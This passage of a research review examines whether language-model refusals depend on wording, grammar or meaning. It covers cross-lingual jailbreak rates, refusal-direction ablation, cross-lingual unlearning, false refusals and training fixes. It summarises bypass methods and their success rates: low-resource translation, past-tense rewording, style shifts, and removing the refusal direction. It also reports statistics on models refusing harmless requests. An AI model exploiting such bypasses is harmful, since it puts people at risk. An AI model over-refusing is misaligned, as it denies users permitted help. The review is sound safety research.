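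For commercial models, the published evidence comes mostly from languages with a lot of text, and none of the results cited here cover Somali or Yoruba. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) switched parts of harmful prompts into Spanish or Chinese, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4 and 99.5% of them in all nine combinations. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the company's report on testing Claude Opus 4.1, gives results for single harmful requests in English only. The company later tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's system card, 97.84% of its responses were harmless, with minimal differences between languages.

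*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise that relied on human annotators, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The safeguards in other languages were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them and strongest on intellectual property.

### Grammar or data

The best comparison of language groups comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested probes. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, they gave three open models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. The table shows averages where a row covers several languages.

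| Languages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Dutch, French, German, Italian, Polish, Russian, Spanish | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 18% | 19% | 5% |
| Thai | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Yoruba | 83% | 74% | 57% |

The models answered more harmful prompts in the four distant high-resource languages than in the European ones, so an unfamiliar form may weaken refusal somewhat. Within this group, Llama did worst in Japanese and Korean, which both put the verb last, answering 25% and 29% of the prompts. But it answered only 6% in Arabic, which is also very unlike English, and 4% in Russian, which has a different alphabet, no articles and much freer word order. These languages also differ in how much training text they have, so the table doesn't show whether grammar caused the extra failures.

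Yoruba fares far worse than any of them, although its basic word order is subject, verb, object, as in English. Zulu has the same order, and GPT-4 did worse in it than in any other language Yong and colleagues tried. If distance from English grammar were the main problem, results should have been worse in Japanese and Korean than in Yoruba and Zulu. They were better, which suggests that scarce data matters much more than grammar.

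*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* offers two hypotheses about how scarce data in a language could cause failures. A model that saw too little of the language in pretraining might not recognise the instruction or the harm in it, while one that saw too little in safety training might recognise the harm but not be inclined to refuse. Testing these hypotheses properly would require models that differ only in how much of the language they saw in pretraining, or only in how much they saw in safety training.

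Neuwinger and colleagues ran training experiments that partly address whether safety fine-tuning attaches to sentence structure or to meaning. They fine-tuned open models on refusals and ordinary answers in 44 languages, then trained them on preferences between their own responses. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while its refusals of matching harmless requests barely changed, from 4.5% to 5.3%. Across the models they trained, the models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included.

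If models had failed in those languages only because they couldn't understand the requests, refusal training in other languages shouldn't have helped. The models must have understood enough for the new training to carry over. This also counts against the idea that refusal training needs examples in every language. The choice of training language still matters, though, since *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Neuwinger et al., 2026) found that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly.

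The safety gains came with drawbacks. Llama's score on a set of maths problems fell from 84% to 68.5%. Olmo 3 7B became much safer too, with unsafe answers falling from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of its improvement may just come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Other models make the opposite mistake in less common languages and refuse harmless prompts. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts. Such refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2% of these in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages. A model that only lacked refusal training in Punjabi should refuse too little, so the Mistral result looks more like trouble telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

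### The refusal direction across languages

Wang and colleagues also used the method of Arditi and colleagues to compute a refusal direction for each language from the models' activations. They then tested whether a direction from one language controlled refusal in the others.

Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, raising the rate of harmful answers to around 90% or more in most other languages. Adding a direction made models refuse more. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B answered none of the harmful requests in most languages.

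This is strong evidence that the models don't learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. That result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues computed each direction only after discarding harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. They therefore compared refusals across languages, which leaves open what is different about the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

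Their explanation for those is that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For a request whose average distance is *a* to others of its own kind and *b* to requests of the other kind,

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai.

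Yet the score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, although the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Weak separation therefore can't explain why Yoruba does so much worse. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score. Two groups can be distinct even if both fall short of whatever level triggers a refusal.

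Wang and colleagues found that the activations of harmful requests the models answered lay between those of harmful requests they refused and those of harmless requests. They took the difference between the average activations for answered and refused harmful requests. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the answered ones, the models refused nearly all of them. The models seem to use the same refusal signal in each language, but the signal is weaker in some. That would fit the account of refusal as a sum that has to pass a threshold.

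The measurements can't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't refuse, because they come from the point where refusal begins, after the separate harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found. In Yoruba, failure to detect harm may not be the only problem. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma cut harmful answers in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, so the model often failed to refuse even with a strengthened signal.

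### What transfer means for structure

Strong transfer between distant languages rules out the simplest version of the claim that refusal attaches to syntax. A Mandarin request contains none of the English function words or word sequences that the model might have learned as cues for refusal. If a model trained mostly on English refusals still refuses the request, the refusal must depend on something that translation preserves.

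Translation preserves a sentence's grammatical mood as well as its meaning. Models may represent a command in similar ways in English and Mandarin, much as primes in one language affect sentence structure in another. The "imperative" feature that Klerings and colleagues found could in principle respond to commands in any language. Refusal that transfers between languages could therefore depend on the harmful content and implied purpose of a request, or partly on an abstract representation of its grammatical form.

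The sizes of the effects offer rough support for the view that refusal depends on a request's implied purpose. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 2.7% of instructions in Mandarin and 3.7% in Arabic. GPT-4o, a later model, did so on the first try for 57% of English requests reworded as questions about the past. Translation changes almost all of the wording but preserves the apparent purpose, whereas the past tense keeps much of the wording but makes the asker seem interested in history. The models and requests differ, but it is hard to see why a model that relied on surface form would refuse so much more reliably in a new language than in a new tense.

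The next experiment could combine the two kinds of rewording by translating commands, questions and conditionals into several high-resource languages. Mandarin would be especially useful because its verbs have no tense, so a question about the past relies on time expressions and other markers. If those questions got past refusals as often as English ones, verb forms couldn't be the cause. If conditionals were risky in English but not in Japanese or Arabic, a cue specific to English would look more likely again.

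### Unlearning in one language

The evidence on unlearning is much less encouraging. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) sums up earlier studies as finding that forgetting across languages is often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, planted false details in 100 real news stories and trained copies of Llama 3 8B on them, each in one of nine languages: English, four other high-resource languages (Chinese, French, German and Russian) or four low-resource ones (Armenian, Hausa, Javanese and Urdu). The false details spread unevenly to other languages. The copy trained in Hausa repeated 82 out of 100 when asked in Hausa, and at most 11 when asked in any other language.

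They then used gradient ascent to unlearn the false details, while continuing to train on real news. When the model had learned the details in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers whatever language the question was in, so the unlearning transferred well across languages with very different grammars.

When the details came from another language, the choice of unlearning language mattered a great deal. The table shows how the number of false answers changed.

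| Unlearned in | Questions in English | Questions in the original language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Little change, sometimes a rise |
| The original language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Both, half each | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

Unlearning in a variety of languages evidently isn't enough on its own. After unlearning in 20 languages other than English and the original language, false answers rose by 30% in English, 25% in other high-resource languages and 117% in low-resource ones.

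Lu and Koehn found that questions in high-resource languages mostly got answers in English or the language of the question, while questions in low-resource languages often got answers in the language of the false news. They conclude that the first group of answers draws on knowledge shared between languages, and the second on knowledge still tied to the original text. That would explain why unlearning in only English or only the original language was not enough.

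However, some of the apparent forgetting may be a general loss of ability. In a repeat of the experiment with a post-trained version of Llama 3, unlearning in the original language cut accuracy on general problems from 92% to 67% in English and from 64% to 26% in Urdu. A model that has lost much of its Urdu will repeat fewer false details in Urdu. The combined method kept accuracy at 92% in English and 63% in Urdu, so its success is more convincing.

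### One fact or ten copies

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, translated TOFU's data on invented authors into ten languages and trained Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They had the model unlearn two of these authors in one language at a time. The unlearning mostly affected only that language. After unlearning in English, for example, the model invented a prize when asked in English what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won, but still gave the correct one when asked in French.

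The models had learned the facts differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Lu and Koehn's 94%. Lu and Koehn's model was trained on each false detail in a single language, while Farashah and colleagues' model was trained on each fact in ten. The second model may have memorised ten partly separate sentences, so unlearning one would not necessarily affect the others. Wu and colleagues found something similar within English, where models partly learned the sentence instead of the fact.

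*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Its score measures how much knowledge persists in other languages when a model can no longer give it in one. The average score was 0.15 to 0.37 for the other languages used in training and 0.10 to 0.15 for languages held out of it. Some knowledge remained even in the held-out languages, so separate copies don't fully explain why it persists.

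Some failures to transfer are uninformative. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) warns against unlearning only in English. In one set of its results, scores on the material to be forgotten stayed at 0.98 to 1.00 in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian, but gradient ascent had lowered the English score only to between 0.87 and 0.92, so there was little forgetting to transfer.

Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove stereotypes about nationalities by training the model to choose "Unknown" in multiple-choice questions. Unlearning in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in every language. This may have transferred so well because the model had to learn a new response rather than lose a fact, which is closer to refusal training than to strict unlearning. The comparison is not conclusive, since the stereotypes came from pretraining and the facts about authors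 came from recent fine-tuning.

### Syntax, script and relatedness

Farashah and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that grammar affects unlearning across languages. They compared how much unlearning transferred between each pair of languages with three kinds of distance taken from a database of the world's languages. Unlearning tended to transfer more between languages with similar grammar, and syntactic distance had the strongest correlation with transfer, between 0.35 and 0.40 depending on the unlearning method.

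A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share vocabulary, an alphabet and a history, any of which might help unlearning transfer between them. Another measure, inventory distance, compares the sets of speech sounds that languages use. It also correlated with transfer, at 0.22 to 0.30, even though a model trained on text receives no sound as input. The distances are probably, at least partly, a proxy for general relatedness between languages.

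Grammatical distance also can't explain why transfer depends on direction, because the distance between two languages is the same both ways. With one method, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the forgotten answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, but unlearning in Russian reduced their probability in English to 20% of its earlier value.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found the opposite tendency: unlearning in English usually carried over to other languages better than unlearning in those languages carried over to English. Most of the standard methods they tried failed even when both the unlearning and the testing were in English, so their conclusions rest largely on their own method, which finds and removes directions in the model's weights associated with the facts to be forgotten.

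In their most useful experiment for separating form from meaning, they wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions of TOFU in the Latin alphabet, which changes the script but not the words or grammar. Unlearning in English carried over better to romanised Hindi than to Hindi in its usual script, and they saw a similar pattern for Chinese. Syntax can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both scripts. The script does change how a model divides text into tokens, and some of the model's knowledge seems to be tied to those tokens.

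Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in every language but one and tested the remaining language. This always worked better than unlearning in a single language. Unlearning in 20 languages failed in Lu and Koehn's experiment, but those languages excluded the one in which the model had learned the false details. Unlearning in many languages probably helps only if they include the ones in which the model learned the fact. Transfer also improved from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and between two generations of Mistral's models, so some of the failure to transfer between languages may come from weak multilingual ability and shrink as models improve.

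## Harmless requests refused for their wording

"Where can I shoot a good photo?" is a harmless question, but the word "shoot" also appears in harmful ones. A model that refused requests only for their meaning would suggest some places, while one that refused partly for their form might decline because of that word. Researchers call this mistake a false refusal. False refusals are useful evidence because they involve harmless requests that share some of their form with harmful ones.

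### XSTest

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The questions cover ten types, with 25 of each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and definitions. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by slightly changing the safe ones, for example by turning a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they never refuse.

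Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Removing the system prompt cut these figures to 14% and 16%, which shows that much of the caution came from the prompt and not from training alone. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%.

Röttger and colleagues explain these refusals as "lexical overfitting". If words like "killing" appear almost only in harmful requests during safety training, the model can learn to treat the words themselves as a reason to refuse. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the training data.

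In some of its answers, Llama 2 evidently picked up the harmless meaning of a request, but an alarming word still seems to have pushed it towards refusal, much as one strong signal could push a sum over a threshold. When asked about killing someone in a video game, it refused to explain how to do so "whether in a video game or in real life". When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities, then listed ways to pass the time.

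### False refusals in 2026

The leading models now rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4 and 2.8% of these prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%.

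A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before Opus 5 could answer. These blocks look like refusals to the user, but they don't show whether the model's own training attached to sentence structure or to meaning. Anthropic said the classifiers for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, would continue to block some benign uses out of caution.

XSTest is also no longer a very good measure of false refusals. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared several existing tests with a newer one that generates its own borderline questions. Models' results on OR-Bench correlated fairly well with their results on the new test (0.60), but their XSTest results had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.16). Models from the Qwen 3.5 family still refused 16 to 22% of the new test's harmless questions.

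Across all models, false refusals were most common on hate and discrimination (16%) and on sensitive history and politics (13%). They were rare on illegal activities (3%), where words like "steal" and "drug" are probably common. Many of today's false refusals may therefore come from caution about a topic. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research, also suggests this. On its results page, among models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous prompts, refusal rates on benign ones range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. This gap presumably reflects how cautious each developer chose to be about biology.

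### Changing one word

To show that a word affects refusals, researchers have to change the word without changing the topic. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this with eight recent open models. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one content word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The sentence kept its structure and, according to an independent judge, its meaning. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they expected to be unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points.

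This is clear evidence that refusal depends partly on individual words. But the researchers had picked the words they expected to matter most, and the models had already refused these prompts, so a drop of at most 28 points leaves much of the refusal unexplained.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examined another possible cause of these refusals. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and refusal training pairs these with a refusal too. They removed the harm from their training requests and kept the rest, leaving requests such as one for the steps to access a filing cabinet "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on the harmful originals and some ordinary requests, it refused 71.4%.

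Light paraphrasing barely reduced refusals of the leftover requests. The model still refused 70.6% of them, so it had not memorised exact sentences. Removing some of the objects and events the requests mentioned lowered the rate to 45.4%. But the light paraphrase of the filing-cabinet request is still a command and still mentions a filing cabinet, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of content from that of a few nouns.

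### The refusal statement and the rationale

Unlike those studies, which changed the requests, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the training responses in *Refuse without Refusal*. A typical safety response contains a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They rewrote 256 responses from an existing safety dataset to contain only the statement, only the rationale, or both. In other versions, they moved the statement to the middle or end, or varied how specific the rationale was, for example by describing either "this kind of behavior" or counterfeiting as illegal.

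They added 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned four base models on each version. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that the models then answered.

| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
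| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Specific rationale only | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Training on rationales alone greatly reduced false refusals in all four models. Much of the harm from the statement came from its position, since moving it from the beginning to the end recovered about 40 to 85% of the difference. A second set of harmless questions, OKTest, gave similar results. One-sentence rationales, about as long as the statements, kept most of the advantage, so length wasn't the reason for it.

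Models trained on rationales alone were about as safe as those trained on both parts. A model trained on rationales tends to respond to a harmful request by explaining the danger, without saying that it won't help. On one set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2 to 6% for Llama and from 0 to 6% for Mistral. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, though, the two kinds of training never differed by more than three points on either harmful set, and neither was consistently safer. On four tests that include attempts to get around refusals, the average rates were 20% and 21% for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral.

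Results like these depend on a judge that recognises a refusal even when it contains no apology. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) measured a refusal rate of 53.5% when it searched one model's responses to unsafe prompts for stock opening phrases, and 97.5% when it used a trained classifier on the same responses. Kim and Kim used a language model as their judge. For the harmless questions, they gave it stricter instructions that also counted evasive answers as refusals, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

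### How a fixed phrase might cause false refusals

Kim and Kim propose that a fixed opening phrase becomes tied to surface cues in the prompt. Many training requests containing "kill" have responses that begin with the same apology, so the model learns to produce it when the word appears. A rationale has to fit the particular request, so the model must use more of the request's content to write one.

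An opening phrase that didn't express refusal had almost the same effect as the refusal statement. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 44% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 71% for rationales alone. Replacing the usual refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones raised the share of safe questions answered from 39% to 55%, which suggests that repetition causes about half of the statement's effect.

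Neither result shows what the models learned to associate with the phrase. Kim and Kim therefore trained five more models, one for each of five risky words, and added the refusal statement only when the training request contained that model's word. The other safety responses gave only a rationale. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. The table shows the percentage answered, so each question counts for two percentage points.

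| Word in the question | Rationales only | Statement tied to another word | Statement tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

Some of these drops are only a few answers, and the models answered fewer questions about money whichever word the statement was tied to. But for each word, the model trained to apologise for that word answered the fewest questions. If the pairing made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,125 (5^5).

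This is good evidence that a refusal phrase can become tied to a word, or at least to a topic. A question about shooting photos shares the word "shoot" with a harmful request but not the topic, so the word is the more likely cue. For "drug" and "money", the cue could be either. Testing questions on the same topics without those words would help show which it is.

Another experiment suggests that this can't be the whole mechanism. Kim and Kim also tested base models without any fine-tuning, giving them a few worked examples in the prompt, including two safety examples. Llama answered 52% of XSTest's safe questions when those two examples contained a statement and a rationale, and 81% when they contained only rationales. Two examples are hardly enough to teach a model to associate a range of risky words with an apology. A simpler explanation is that a stock refusal is always easy to produce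 because it fits any request, whereas a rationale for refusing to discuss photography would be absurd and therefore improbable.

Kim and Kim also examined which words in the prompt most affected the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. They judged the influential words to be meaningful in 78 of 79 XSTest questions after training on rationales alone, but in only seven after training on both rationales and statements. In 48 of the other 72, the influence came from a risky word. However, the first token largely decides whether the model trained with statements refuses, while for the model trained on rationales alone it may just be the first word of an explanation.

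Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from explanations in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. Models trained on a fixed refusal falsely refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 8.0% for models trained on the dataset's original responses and 9.6% for models trained on natural explanations of the harm. But models learned the fixed refusal as easily as an arbitrary fixed sentence, reproducing either one almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for new harmful requests.

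The mix of training data may explain the disagreement. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues describe a mix of 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones, while Kim and Kim used four harmless requests for each harmful one. With more harmless examples, a model has more chances to learn that "kill" is often innocent, so the form of the refusal may matter less. Kim and Kim found the same pattern with as many as 2,048 safety examples, but adding safety examples reduces the share of harmless requests in the data.

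### Words or structure

*Refuse without Refusal* uses "surface cues" to mean words. Words and sentence structure are both part of a request's form, but a model could depend on only one of them. Four versions of the photo question show how to separate the two.

| | Risky word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where can I shoot a good photo? | Where can I take a good photo? |
| Command | Tell me where to shoot a good photo. | Tell me where to take a good photo. |

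A model that refuses harmless requests more often when they contain an alarming word is reacting to the word, while one that refuses commands more often than equivalent questions is reacting to sentence structure. Most tests of false refusals vary only the word. XSTest can't be used to compare commands with questions, because Röttger and colleagues wrote every prompt as a question. Its results show that refusal can depend on form in the broad sense, which includes word choice, but they provide little evidence about syntax. Klerings and colleagues did compare the two sentence types, and found that Gemma 2 2B refused more harmless commands than harmless questions.

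*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, comes closer to testing sentence structure, because its cue is the first word of the request. It examined a dataset that developers use to teach such models to refuse. More than 80% of the harmless requests in the dataset began with "what", while "share" began only unsafe ones. After the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5, an open model, on this dataset, rewriting harmless test questions to begin with "Share" raised its false refusals from 4% to 92%. Before safety training, the model refused 0.4% of the questions in either wording.

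"Share" doesn't suggest violence or crime, so its link to refusal was an accident of the dataset. But replacing "What" with "Share" also turns a question into a command, so either the word or the grammatical mood could have caused the refusals. When Chen and colleagues blanked out "Share", refusal became less likely, but this removes both the word and the command form. Testing commands that begin with "Describe", and questions such as "What can you share about this picture?", would distinguish the effect of the word from that of the command form.

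The cue had much less effect when the training contained no refusals. Chen and colleagues also applied two unlearning methods to the unsafe requests, and beginning a harmless question with "Share" raised false refusals only from 3% to 12% with one and from 1% to 8% with the other. This fits the idea that the effect depends on the model learning to associate a cue with a stock refusal. However, the second method rarely produced a proper refusal when one was needed, and 94% of its responses to unsafe requests were irrelevant.

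## Training on varied wording and on reasons

The link between "Share" and refusal came from an accident in the training data. If the link between commands and refusal arose in a similar way, changing the data should change which sentence forms a model refuses. Researchers have tried rewording the safety examples, adding examples in a form that used to get past refusals, and teaching models the reasons for refusing.

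When a model refuses harmful requests in a particular sentence form, it may do so because its training included that form, or because it learned what harmful requests have in common however people word them. Only tests with forms missing from the training data can distinguish these explanations.

### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues analysed the post-training data of three open model families. They used software to classify the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. The table shows the share of commands.

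| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

The active voice was even more common, at 96 to 97%. The software made almost no mistakes in identifying grammatical mood on 200 benchmark requests, but real prompts are messier than those single, tidy sentences.

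Most of these prompts have nothing to do with safety. The safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data have a more even mix of commands and questions, yet both model families still give more harmful answers to other forms than to commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the surplus of commands in the rest of the data outweighs this more even mix.

That seems unlikely, because the rest of the data mostly teaches the model to carry out commands. For example, 1,000 training prompts might include 100 harmful ones that get refusals, split evenly between commands and questions. If 80% of the other 900 are commands and the rest are questions, the data contain refusals for 50 of 770 commands (6.5%) and 50 of 230 questions (22%). A model that learned this correlation would refuse questions more readily than commands, which is the opposite of what Klerings and colleagues observed.

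Sorting requests into only commands and questions may be too coarse. "If someone wanted to graft an apple tree, how would they do it?" would probably count as a question, so safety data balanced between the two types could still contain hardly any conditionals. The data may also include harmless requests with ordinary answers, and their grammatical mood matters as much as that of the refused requests.

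Klerings and colleagues tested Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models after each stage of post-training and found a gap between forms after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. The later stages widened the gap for some forms and narrowed it for others, with no clear pattern.

### Three versions of the same training

To test whether the data cause the gap, Klerings and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B three times. Each run used a tenth of Tulu 3's supervised data and adjusted only a small set of added weights. One run had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased as commands, and one had them in a mixture of forms. They cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% because supervised training without the later stages tends to cause too many false refusals.

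The table shows ASR@10 for each run.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun form | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

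Averaged over the eight forms, ASR@10 was 66% for the model trained without safety examples, 41% for the model whose safety examples were all commands, and about 12% for the model whose safety examples mixed forms. The three models' scores on general knowledge, instruction following, common sense and maths differed by at most four points.

Klerings and colleagues say this cuts the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for conditionals. In the model trained on mixed forms, commands are the worst case, at 23%.

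Before the model had any safety examples, it gave harmful answers to 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals, a difference of 52 points. Adding safety examples phrased as commands widened the difference to 85 points, mostly by eliminating harmful answers to commands. The examples did very little to prevent harmful answers to conditionals, though they didn't make them more common.

The original gap appeared without any safety examples, so a link between commands and refusals in those examples can't explain it. The base model may have learned some reluctance to answer commands in pretraining, perhaps from text in which people turn down blunt demands. Or it may have tried to answer commands as often as questions but failed more often on commands, since questions often require only general advice. Klerings and colleagues could check this by counting refusals and harmless answers separately.

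Training on mixed forms reversed the effect of form, and commands now drew more harmful answers than any other form. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mixed set contained fewer harmful commands, and because the many harmless commands in the rest of the data encouraged the model to follow instructions. The second reason is consistent with the arithmetic above. But it conflicts with their account of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, in which a surplus of mostly harmless commands leads models to refuse commands more than other forms.

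Klerings and colleagues don't report how often the three models refused harmless requests. A model that had become more cautious about everything would also do well in the table, and general ability tests would barely show this, because few of their questions look dangerous. The researchers treat the experiment as evidence about the cause, not as a finished remedy, because any dataset will have some bias.

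### Forms missing from training

The drop from 85% to 8% shows that varied examples can teach a small model to refuse harmful requests in many forms at once. It doesn't show that the model learned to recognise harm regardless of sentence form, because the mixed training set contained conditionals. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the training and test paraphrases, so the test conditionals probably resembled the training ones in phrasing as well as grammar.

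The run with commands only is a better test of generalisation, since its safety examples didn't include the other seven forms. Compared with the run without safety examples, ASR@10 fell by 81% for statements, by 45 to 47% for present- and future-tense questions, and by 33 to 36% for past-tense and passive questions. It fell by only 18% for the noun form and 6% for conditionals.

The last figure probably understates the improvement, because ASR@10 changes little near the top of its range. If every conditional had the same chance of success, a fall from 90% to 85% in ten tries would mean a fall from about 21% to 17% per try, which is still small.

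Refusal spread to new forms, but very unevenly. It spread most to statements and least to the noun form and conditionals. Implied purpose explains this order better than grammatical similarity does.

The mixed training needs the same kind of test. Researchers could leave out one form at a time, train on the other seven, and check whether the model refuses harmful requests in the missing form. If it refused conditionals without having trained on any, varied wording would have taught it something more general than a separate rule for each form. In a similar test of multilingual refusal training, Neuwinger and colleagues found that models improved almost as much in languages they hadn't trained on. But a command remains a command when translated, so this result doesn't show whether refusal carries over to new sentence forms.

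### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests in the past tense, a form it had not reliably refused. They paired each of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests with a one-sentence refusal. They mixed these pairs with a different number of ordinary conversations for each model, then tested the models on the other 50 requests, again with 20 tries per request. To measure false refusals, they used the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench.

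| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Success of past-tense attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The success rates come from the GPT-4 judge, and the numbers of conversations follow from the percentages of refusals. There were 50 test requests, so the 2% in the fourth row is one request.

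A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but the model also began to refuse harmless requests. The number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, so the difference between refusing 6% and 61% of harmless requests came from the number of ordinary conversations. The mix with the most conversations gave the best compromise. Llama 3 8B was about as vulnerable to the attack (27%) as the model trained on that mix, but it refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance further.

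The test used new requests in the past tense, the form used in training, so it shows that refusal generalised to new content within that form. It doesn't show whether the model became better at refusing requests phrased as conditionals or future-tense questions.

The refusals added to the training data were all for questions about the past, yet the model also refused more harmless commands. It must have learned something that carries across sentence forms, probably a greater wariness of certain topics, but it didn't learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

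Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't measure how often the fine-tuned models refused harmless questions a historian might ask, such as how people once treated a disease or forged coins that are now in museums. These questions share the tense and some of the topics of the examples the models were trained to refuse, so false refusals could well be more common for them than for other harmless questions.

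### Matching the style of harmless examples

Developers who adapt a finished model to a task often train it on thousands of harmless instructions in one style. Xiao and colleagues found, using lists and poems, that this makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests in the same style. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten in the style of the harmless ones.

They tested it by fine-tuning three models on 10,000 instructions in each of six styles. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the percentage-point change in how often harmful requests in the training style succeeded.

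| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
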